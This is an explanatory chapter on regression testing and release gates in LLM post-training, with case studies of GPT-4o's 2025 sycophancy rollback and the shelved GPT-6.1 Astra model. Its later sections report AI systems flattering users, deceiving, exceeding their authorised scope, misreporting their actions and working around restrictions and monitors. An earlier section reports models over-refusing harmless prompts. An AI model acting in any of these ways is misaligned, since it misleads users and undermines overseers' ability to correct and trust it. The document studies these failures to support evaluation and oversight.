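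Averaging two checkpoints fails if the error rises between them. With an error of (x² − 1)², checkpoints at 1 and −1 both have zero error, but their average, at 0, has an error of 1. This can happen with networks trained from different starting weights, because they may do the same job with their neurons in a different order. It is much less likely with checkpoints from one run.

Checkpoints tuned for different skills can still conflict in individual weights. If tuning for coding raises a weight by 0.4 and tuning for writing lowers it by 0.4, averaging leaves the weight unchanged and both skills suffer. Tamine and colleagues mention TIES-merging, which trims the changes and resolves conflicting signs before combining them. Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the checkpoints share, such as a tendency to flatter users.

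EngGPT2's developers tried averaging on a fairly large scale. During preference tuning, Ciarfaglia and colleagues saved 16 checkpoints, one every 100 steps. They then combined the SFT model with between two and six of these at a time, using four kinds of weighting:

- small, equal weights for the checkpoints, so that the SFT model dominated;
- larger equal weights, with the SFT model still included;
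- weights that increased toward the later checkpoints;
- weights that decreased toward the later checkpoints.

Most of the mixtures performed about equally well, but one with small, equal weights had a slight but consistent lead and became the final model. With four checkpoints at 10% each, for example, the final model would be only 40% of the way from the SFT model to the average of those checkpoints. Keeping that much of the SFT model limits drift, much as early stopping does, so the result fits the overoptimization curves.

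This result is only weak evidence for averaging itself. The preference stage as a whole raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 50.7 to 57.3, but Ciarfaglia and colleagues don't give separate scores for the mixtures or the best single checkpoint. There are also 14,876 ways to pick two to six checkpoints from 16, before choosing weights. They tried only some of these, but luck would also produce a slight lead among many nearly equal mixtures.

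## Regression checks after each stage

A rule such as "no drop in coding" checks only the average score, which can rise even when a new model fails some of the tasks that users depend on. So a team also has to look for regressions, meaning individual items that an earlier model handled acceptably and a later one handles worse.

### Counting what broke

Suppose the old model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks. The new one fixes 60 of the old failures and breaks 40 of the old successes.

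| | New model passes | New model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model passed | 660 | 40 |
| Old model failed | 60 | 240 |

A tuning stage can raise accuracy from 70% to 72% even though 4% of tasks go from passing to failing. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, calls the share of tasks that newly fail the negative flip rate.

McNemar's test checks whether the net gain could be luck. It ignores the 900 tasks on which the two models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the other 100 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the statistic

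(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

would reach 4.0 or more about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046). An exact calculation gives 5.7%, so this result is borderline. Comparing 70% with 72% as if the models had faced different tasks would give a p-value of 0.32. Pairing is more sensitive because both models face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

The test measures only the net change. If an update fixes 60 of 1,000 tasks and breaks 60 others, the statistic is zero, yet 6% of tasks newly fail. Echterhoff and colleagues found a more extreme case when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of the questions newly failed. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about 20% would have newly failed. Updates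 with larger gains usually broke less, so average accuracy is least informative about breakage when it barely changes. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, raised accuracy by 8.3 points and broke 3.09% of questions.

Some flips between passing and failing are noise. If two models each pass a task 90% of the time, a single run of each will show a false regression 9% of the time, with the old model passing and the new one failing. Running the old model twice and counting the flips shows how many to expect from sampling alone. HellaSwag avoids sampling noise by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, but retraining the same model with a different random seed would still flip some answers.

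### What to test

| Area | What to compare with the earlier model |
| --- | --- |
| Skills | pass or fail on each task, by subject and language |
| Harmful requests | share refused, and the text of every newly answered one |
| Harmless requests | share refused, especially among those that resemble harmful ones |
| Honesty | accuracy when the user insists on a wrong answer, and admissions of uncertainty |
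| Style | variety, tone, stock phrases and unusual words |
| Length | tokens in the answer and in the reasoning before it |
| Formatting | whether software can read the answer, and whether it is in the user's language |

Harmful and harmless requests need separate tests because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model family whose post-training has four stages, the last two being DPO and training on a written charter. The overall average rose at every stage, from 47.3% to 55.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.2% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Over the alignment stages, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful also rose sharply, a problem that the rising average hid.

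A formatting fault can make a model look as if it has lost a skill. *Olmo 3* reports an example from experiments in preparation for late base-model training. Adding chat data with the special markers that frame each turn cut the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 49.43 to 0. The model had started to write the markers in its answers, which broke the program that extracts the answers. With the same template in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. Reading a few dozen failed answers should come before any retraining.

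Results from a small model don't reliably show which stage to watch in a larger one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Other traits seem to be set early in training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options after either DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggests that SFT set the pattern. A team that sees the same stability in its own pipeline could test such a trait less often.

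### Six stages, score by score

Many published recipes include only the gains that each stage aimed for, as in Chang and colleagues' summary of Rufus-Air, so readers can't tell whether a stage made the model worse at other tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) retested NVIDIA's models on mostly the same set of tests after every stage. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning.

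| After this stage | Chat (ArenaHard) | Strict instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Maths (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
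| Coding | 87.8 | 90.7 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

RLHF raised the chat score by 20.1 points and the coding score by 10.5, though its prompts contained no code, but it lowered strict instruction following by 20.7. The average of the six scores still rose, from 61.8 to 64.7. The instruction stage then raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 40.3 points, but lowered knowledge by 3.3 and chat by 2.1. Maths training raised the maths score by 6.7 points and lowered chat by one. Coding training raised the coding score by 4.1 points and lowered maths and instruction following by 1.4 each. Software engineering training raised its own score by 5.6 points, and no other score in the table fell by more than half a point.

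Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes in the last three stages to evaluation noise and the choice of checkpoint. This is plausible for differences of about a point, but the fall in IFEval is far too large to explain this way. A check after RLHF should have flagged it, but stopping the run would have been a mistake because the next stage more than recovered the loss. It makes sense to use checks between stages mainly for diagnosis and to require the final candidate to pass.

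The stage tables contain no test of refusals or honesty, and they give the IFEval score only for answers without long reasoning. This model scored 85.3 with reasoning switched on, so a team whose product offers both modes needs to test both.

### Why a later stage undoes an earlier one

Preference tuning can weaken skills that the new data doesn't exercise. In 2023, Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the second, and people reading the results noticed that the model had become worse at writing lines that rhyme. For later versions, Meta used the best answers from all the earlier ones. It reported that this fixed the problem but published no figures. Nobody had a rhyming benchmark, which is a reason to have people read a varied set of answers after each stage. The Olmo 3 team runs this kind of "vibe-test" on each candidate checkpoint from SFT and DPO,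 alongside its benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so existing behaviors keep appearing and survive if they still earn reward. This protection presumably depends on prompts that call for those behaviors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code alone. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%. Results from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, showed no trend over the same steps. The model may still have held the information but become worse at using it, although the paper warns that the lack of a trend doesn't prove this.

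Competing objectives better explain the swings in NVIDIA's table. The reward model in the RLHF stage gave higher scores to qualities that people like, which can conflict with an exact word limit or a required format. The program that scored the instruction stage did not measure quality, so a bad 200-word summary could earn full reward when the limit was 300 words. In early experiments, this lowered the chat scores.

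An unreliable scoring method can also lower a model's performance. When Wang and colleagues left maths prompts in the RLHF data, where a reward model scored them less reliably than a program would have, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%.

The order of stages determines which regressions remain at the end. Wang and colleagues tried instruction training before RLHF and reported much worse results, but gave no scores. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) put instruction training first. Its new RLHF stage used a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement, and had a negligible effect on instruction scores. RLHF could therefore come later and repair the chat scores. NVIDIA had also changed the SFT data and the training tasks, so the two reports don't isolate the effect of order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* concludes that the best order depends on the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* partly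 avoids the ordering problem by training on most tasks together, so that each update reflects all of them.

### The same methods in a different order

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of stage order. It used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The main experiment covered 495 combinations of three base models, three pairs of groups, 11 mixtures and five sequences of training stages.

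The study counts only the answers that match one of the two groups, and measures agreement as the share of those that match the first group. If a model matches Democrats on 70 questions, Republicans on 28 and neither on two, its score is 70/98, or 0.71. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.11.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified it least, and swapping the last two stages made the amplification much stronger. The paper suggests that DPO makes the model so sure of its answers that GRPO has few differing answers to compare. For example, if GRPO samples eight answers and the model picks one of two options 99% of the time, all eight agree in 92% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. If the model picks that option 70% of the time, all eight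 agree in only 6% of groups.

The low amplification had a drawback, which appeared in a second experiment where the researchers gave models a preference and then tried to remove it. Another round of SFT on a roughly balanced set removed the preference from every starting point. DPO on balanced data left most of it in place, and removing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting points, no mixture restored balance on the paths that included GRPO.

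Two models with the same final score could also differ in how easily further training changed their answers. The researchers fine-tuned three-stage models on the opposing group's answers. Models that had been Democratic since the first stage switched their answers on 28% of questions, compared with 83% for models that began Republican and became Democratic later. If that holds for other behaviour, a repaired regression is more likely to return than a new fault is to appear, and the team should keep testing for it in later rounds.

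The experiments tested multiple-choice opinions and used training sets made almost entirely of them, so the effects may differ in size in a production model. However, amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general task data.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Safety training is a special case because the next person to fine-tune a model may not be thinking about safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data with no harmful examples, and both models then complied with more harmful requests than before (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2024).

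Recent full pipelines don't show a general decline in safety. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model rose from 64.8 after SFT to 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning, then reached 83.6 when the team extended the reinforcement learning. Its SFT and DPO data included safety examples, while the reinforcement learning covered only maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. With Apertus 1.5, the more visible problem was that the model refused too often.

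Qi and colleagues' result is still a reason to worry about stages that train without safety data. Their models are several generations old, so the size of the effect needs to be measured again on current ones. Nobody can tell in advance whether a stage will increase or decrease refusals, so developers should run both refusal tests after every stage, including one that trains only on maths. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has to run the tests on the customers' versions too.

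### How many alarms to allow

A check at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Real checks overlap, which lowers this chance, but false alarms are still common enough that a team investigating every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks, so each of the 40 checks triggers an alarm only if its p-value is 0.00125 or lower. If 100 tasks change their result, the net loss needed to trigger an alarm rises from 20 tasks to 34. This prevents most false alarms, but more real regressions go undetected.

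It is usually better to retest every alarm on new prompts. When nothing has regressed, forty checks at the 5% significance level raise two false alarms on average, and retesting those alarms at the same level reduces the average to 0.1. However, if each test catches a real regression 80% of the time, both will catch it only 64% of the time, so the tests need more prompts. For rare and serious failures, it is safer to accept the extra false alarms and have someone review every alarm.

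### Showing that nothing got much worse

"No significant drop" is a poor standard because a small enough test will almost never detect one. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. Before testing, the team picks a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The candidate passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the negative of that margin.

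Suppose the margin is two points and a candidate fixes 45 of 1,000 tasks but breaks 50. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.61). The estimated change is −0.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to +1.4, so a loss of more than two points remains possible and the candidate fails. With the same rates on 4,000 tasks, the interval runs from −1.5 to +0.5, and the candidate passes.

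Smaller margins require tests with more tasks. If two equally good models get different results on 10% of tasks, these are the numbers of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 points | 870 |
| 2 points | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 7,840 |

Llama 1 and Llama 2 differed on nearly 21% of HellaSwag questions, which would double these numbers. Requiring a candidate to pass many tests also makes it more likely that a good one fails. A candidate exactly as good as the old model, with an 80% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, passes them all about once in 7,500 attempts. Raising that chance to 99% per test takes 2.3 times as many tasks, and the candidate then passes all 40 tests 67% of the time. Strict margins are therefore practical for a handful of important measures, and poor results on the rest can prompt a closer look.

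A margin in percentage points is also a poor fit for dangerous failures. A two-point margin would let a new model answer 20 more of every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. Requiring every candidate to pass a fixed list of cases is stricter, but a model that passes 300 independent cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

### A baseline that stays put

If each of five stages is allowed to lose one point against the stage before, a model that starts at 80 can finish at 75 without failing a check. The same loss can build up over five releases if each candidate only has to match its predecessor. Comparing every stage with a fixed baseline, such as the model that users have now, catches the total loss. Comparing each stage with the previous one still helps to find where the loss occurred.

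The Olmo 3 Think model shows why one baseline may not be enough. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval went like this.

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Against the previous one | Against SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 69.1 | | |
| DPO | 78.6 | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | −4.4 | +5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | −5.1 | 0 |

The model gained from DPO and later lost the whole gain, which a comparison of only the final model with the SFT model would miss. Both drops are at least 2.5 times the expected noise between two single runs of this test, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

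Using the best earlier checkpoint as a second baseline, and remeasuring it on new prompts, would catch this. It would also flag the knowledge score in NVIDIA's table, which rose in each of the last three stages but ended 2.1 points below the peak it reached after RLHF. Some of that peak may have been noise.

### Repairing the damage

Replaying old data is the oldest remedy, and Meta used it for the rhyming regression. *Olmo 3* reports its effect during a stage of base training that teaches the model to handle long documents. In an early experiment, a mixture with 34% ordinary shorter data lowered a set of general scores by 2.5 points, while one with 66% lowered them by 0.8. Replaying more old data leaves less of the training for the new skill.

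If two rewards conflict, more old data may not help, and the team has to retrain with a better reward. For their models that always reason at length, Wang and colleagues combined an instruction-following check with a reward-model score. An answer gets zero if it breaks the instruction and 1 + σ(s) otherwise, where σ is the sigmoid function and s is the answer's reward-model score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. An average answer that follows the instruction gets 1.5 and one a standard deviation better gets 1.73, so a short, bad summary no longer ties with a good one. The 8-billion-parameter version's chat score still fell from 89.9 to 86.3, while its IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3.

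*Nemotron-Cascade 2* repairs several losses at once with on-policy distillation. For each area, the team picks the saved checkpoint that scored best on validation tests and uses it as a teacher. Each token in the current model's answer then gets the signal

log(teacher's probability) − log(current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token 40% and the current model gives it 20%, the token gets +0.69, so training makes it more likely. The training took only 40 to 50 steps. The maths teacher was the SFT checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, which implies that the stages in between had not improved maths and had probably harmed it. The method works only if the team has kept its old checkpoints and knows what each was good at. Averaging the new weights with older ones is simpler and can recover part of a loss, but it also loses part of the gain.

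Reverting a change is the surest repair when the team knows which change caused the fault. If one of eight changes caused it, testing half of the remaining changes at a time finds it in three training runs, while removing them one at a time could take seven. Halving fails if two changes cause the fault only in combination, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o.

Echterhoff and colleagues try to prevent item-level regressions during training. Their setting is a base model with a small add-on, an adapter, for each task. When a new base model arrives, the developer trains a new adapter as usual. *MUSCLE* then trains it further, token by token:

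1. If the adapted model already predicts the correct next token, training keeps it close to the new model's probabilities.
2. If it doesn't, training moves it toward the old model's probabilities.

On HellaSwag, this cut the share of newly failing questions between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.27% to 6.10%, a 41% reduction. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, perhaps because the result combines knowledge from both models. Total errors fell by 24%, so greater accuracy accounts for much of the reduction in new failures, but probably not all of it.

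The benefit was largest where the old and new models were about equally good. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, the method slightly increased the share of newly failing HellaSwag questions, from 3.09% to 3.33%. Between Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of school maths problems, and Phi 1.5, it prevented almost no regressions and lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. The experiments used small models from 2023 and earlier, tested them on single tasks with known answers, and required the old and new models to share a vocabulary. The 40% reduction may not hold for a chat model after preference tuning.

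### Regressions that someone wanted

Regression checks can penalise a model for losing behaviour that it ought to lose. A model that stops flattering people will do worse with a judge who likes flattery, and one that stops explaining how to pick a particular lock will newly fail a test item written when the policy allowed it. This problem is greatest for *MUSCLE*, which also counts it as a fault when a model replaces one wrong answer with another. Echterhoff and colleagues reason that users learn to work around familiar mistakes. That is a fair reason to keep a wrong date format that other software already corrects for, but a bad reason to preserve a bias. The paper acknowledges that its method could pass biases from the old model to the new one.

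A regression test has to compare the old and new models' answers with what the developer wants now. The old model's answer is only evidence of what users have come to expect. When the policy changes, the team should rewrite the affected test items and rerun the old model on them.

A team can excuse any loss by calling it intentional after seeing it. Writing down the expected losses before training, with a limit for each, makes that harder. If a team plans to make answers shorter, it might accept a five-point drop on a test whose judge scores long answers higher, but no drop in factual accuracy. The longer Olmo 3 run scored five points lower on AlpacaEval and 20 points higher on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions. That looks like a good trade for a model meant mainly for reasoning and a doubtful one for a general chat assistant. The extra refusals in Apertus 1.5 are harder to defend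 as a choice, since few developers intend their models to refuse harmless questions.

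## Release gates: tests that can stop a model

A regression check can show that a candidate has got worse at something, but somebody still has to decide whether that is bad enough to keep it from users. A release gate is a test or review whose failure stops a candidate from moving on. It needs four parts:

- a claim about the model, for example that it gives no more help with weapons than the current model does;
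- a threshold, which the team sets before it sees any results;
- someone with the authority to block the release;
- a rule for exceptions, covering who may override a failure, on what grounds, and what they have to write down.

If failing a test can't block a release, the team is only tracking the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in early 2025 the company could block a launch over tests of whether malicious users could get harmful help. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block launches, so in principle a model could have become more deceptive and still been released.

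A team has to set the threshold before it sees the score, because almost any score looks acceptable when there is a launch date to meet. If the team wanted 95% and the candidate gets 93%, someone will argue that the two-point gap is within the noise, and they may be right.

A rule for exceptions is useful because deadlines and emergencies produce exceptions anyway, and without a rule nobody records them. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on the most severe risks, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

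### What gets past a gate

Suppose 10% of candidate models have a serious fault, and a release gate blocks 80% of those but also wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it blocks 80 of the 100 faulty models and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The other 875 pass, and 20 of them, about 2.3%, are faulty. Of the 125 blocked models, 80 are faulty, or 64%.

Those shares depend heavily on how common faults are to begin with.

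| Candidates with a serious fault | Faulty share of passed models | Faulty share of blocked models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 87% |

If a team's candidate models are nearly always sound, most of its blocks will be false alarms, and the team will be tempted to loosen the gate. Just after changing its whole training recipe, a team should trust a pass much less than usual, even though the test is the same.

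A release gate weakens quickly when teams can resubmit blocked models. If a team makes small changes that leave the fault in place, and each test has an independent 80% chance of catching it, the model has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. A team that resubmits a blocked model should therefore explain what caused the failure and what it changed, and the model should be tested on new prompts.

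A second gate helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Otherwise, it only adds wrongful blocks. With two independent gates of the kind above, the faulty share of passed models drops from 2.3% to 0.5%, while wrongful blocks rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

A release gate's real error rates are hard to measure. A company can learn about missed faults from problems after release, but it rarely finds out whether a blocked model was sound, because that model never reaches users. A partial solution is to submit models with deliberately planted faults and count how many the gate catches. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the share caught is probably an upper limit on the share of natural faults the gate would catch.

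### GPT-4o in April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training. The company tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

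Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can do this. Say the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while some new signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new signal has weight w and the main one has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

With w at 0.25, the candid answer still scores 0.15 higher than the flattering one, so a team that tests this change alone will see nothing wrong. Suppose a second change adds another signal that favors the same answers and carries another 25% of the weight. It also passes when tested alone, but with both changes w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and the model learns to flatter.

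OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, in the following steps.

| Review step | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | generally good |
| Spot checks | experts' impressions from using the model | some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide | no reported failure |
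| A/B test | ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | users seemed to like it |

If a model might have dangerous new abilities, the company also tests whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has employees and outsiders attack it.

None of these steps tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. The hands-on testers had no instructions to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

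OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, even though a few experts were uneasy. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

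In that statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In its longer account, published on May 2, it blamed several changes and hedged its explanation. Neither document includes a training run without the feedback reward, so how much that reward contributed remains OpenAI's estimate.

### Which part failed

The gate lacked its first part, a claim that the new model was no more sycophantic than the old one, and without that claim there was nothing to set a threshold for. Stricter thresholds on the existing tests wouldn't have helped much, since those tests measured other things. The exception rule wasn't the problem either, because nobody overrode a failed test.

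The A/B test measured nearly the same proxy that the model had just been trained on. It counted thumbs ratings, among other signals of what users liked, and the training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs up. A model trained that way should do well on such a test whether it has improved or learned to flatter users, so the test was a poor safeguard against problems the other tests missed.

The process also failed because the expert testers had no authority to block the launch. They could report doubts, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the numbers and went with the numbers. The company now calls this the wrong decision. It's less clear that it was unreasonable at the time, because testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. How reasonable it was depends heavily on how often this happens, which OpenAI doesn't report.

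Suppose the testers have this feeling about half of faulty candidates and a fifth of sound ones, and 10% of candidates are faulty. The feeling then raises the chance of a fault to about 22%. At that level, delaying is worth it if releasing a faulty model does more than 3.6 times as much harm as holding back a sound one, a condition easily met for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The good offline scores shouldn't have lowered the 10% estimate much, because passing a test that doesn't measure a fault is little evidence that the fault is absent.

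OpenAI promised several reforms. It would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals and even if A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline and A/B tests;
- give more weight to spot checks;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
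- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The company had said nothing in advance about the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

The promise to block on qualitative signals fixes both the claim and the authority, but it doesn't set a threshold. A workable version might at least set a number before testing starts: if two of ten testers independently describe the same problem, the launch waits until somebody has measured it.

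These reforms didn't stop every personality fault from reaching users. GPT-5.1, whose odd overfamiliarity led to the goblin investigation, came out six months after OpenAI made these promises. Perhaps the fault was too mild to block a launch, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found the fault and accepted it or missed it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

The clearest public case of an alignment test stopping a major release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

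Jain described the failure to the *Wall Street Journal* as GPT-6.1 doing worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two problems are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to correct.

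The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) relays the *Journal*'s report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, the kind of work in which exceeding instructions does the most harm.

In its September statements, OpenAI left out the two scores, the threshold and the size of the drop. It didn't say whether it had fixed the threshold before testing, who made the final decision, or how many earlier candidates had failed the same tests. Without the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the gate worked as designed or someone made a good judgement on the day. They also can't rule out a false alarm, although this is less likely because two related tests pointed the same way.

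If the predecessor's scores served as the threshold, the threshold was weak. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the report's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A rule of "no worse than the last model" would let each later version attack as often. This is the same moving-baseline problem as with coding scores, but the stakes are much higher.

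OpenAI told reporters that it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings. That makes sense if the deception came from post-training, because a new post-training run might not reproduce it, but the company hasn't publicly explained the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and a buyer would want to know whether it passed the same two tests at the same threshold.

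### What the three companies' rules can block

Each of the largest developers has a written policy on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three of these policies by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, found that all three set conditions for halting deployment, and even development, if the developer's safeguards are insufficient. The policies mostly concern what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon. They cover ordinary alignment faults less, and presumably none of them would block the release of a model that flatters its users.

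OpenAI has gone furthest in treating alignment results as grounds for blocking a release, through the 2025 reforms and then the Astra decision. Its rules are now spread across several documents, and OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, connects the company's practices with Californian and European law, and its risk process covers public releases and some internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing under internal deployment, the step before public release. If the company follows that order, a model should be tested before OpenAI's staff can use it widely.

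That order seems to be partly a response to an earlier incident, in which OpenAI had to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks after it worked around its restrictions. Before bringing the model back, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases from the earlier deployment, which tested the monitor more than the model. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but objected that monitoring can't be the long-term answer if the model keeps trying to get around its instructions.

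Anthropic's main policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. The company marks the changes in each published version, so outsiders can see them. But with revisions this frequent, a threshold may have changed since a training run began. Anthropic also has a policy that protects employees from retaliation if they report a breach of the framework. This gives the exception rule some force, because an employee may notice and report an exception that nobody recorded.

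Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a new model can be used internally to help with research on its successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments, including alignment assessments, each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set alert thresholds on tests of dangerous capabilities. When a model crosses one, the company draws up a response plan, which bodies such as its AGI Safety Council have to approve. The alert starts a review but doesn't stop the model by itself, so the real gate is the council's decision. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

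### Gates before training continues

In a pipeline that repeats, a release gate comes late, because a model that fails it can still write or judge training answers for the next model. This is roughly how the goblins spread between OpenAI's models. Using capable agents internally is also a risk in itself. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development.

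OpenAI paused a training run in August 2026 because it had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's agents had also recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

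On the day OpenAI confirmed the Astra cancellation, it published guidelines for making such decisions routinely. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

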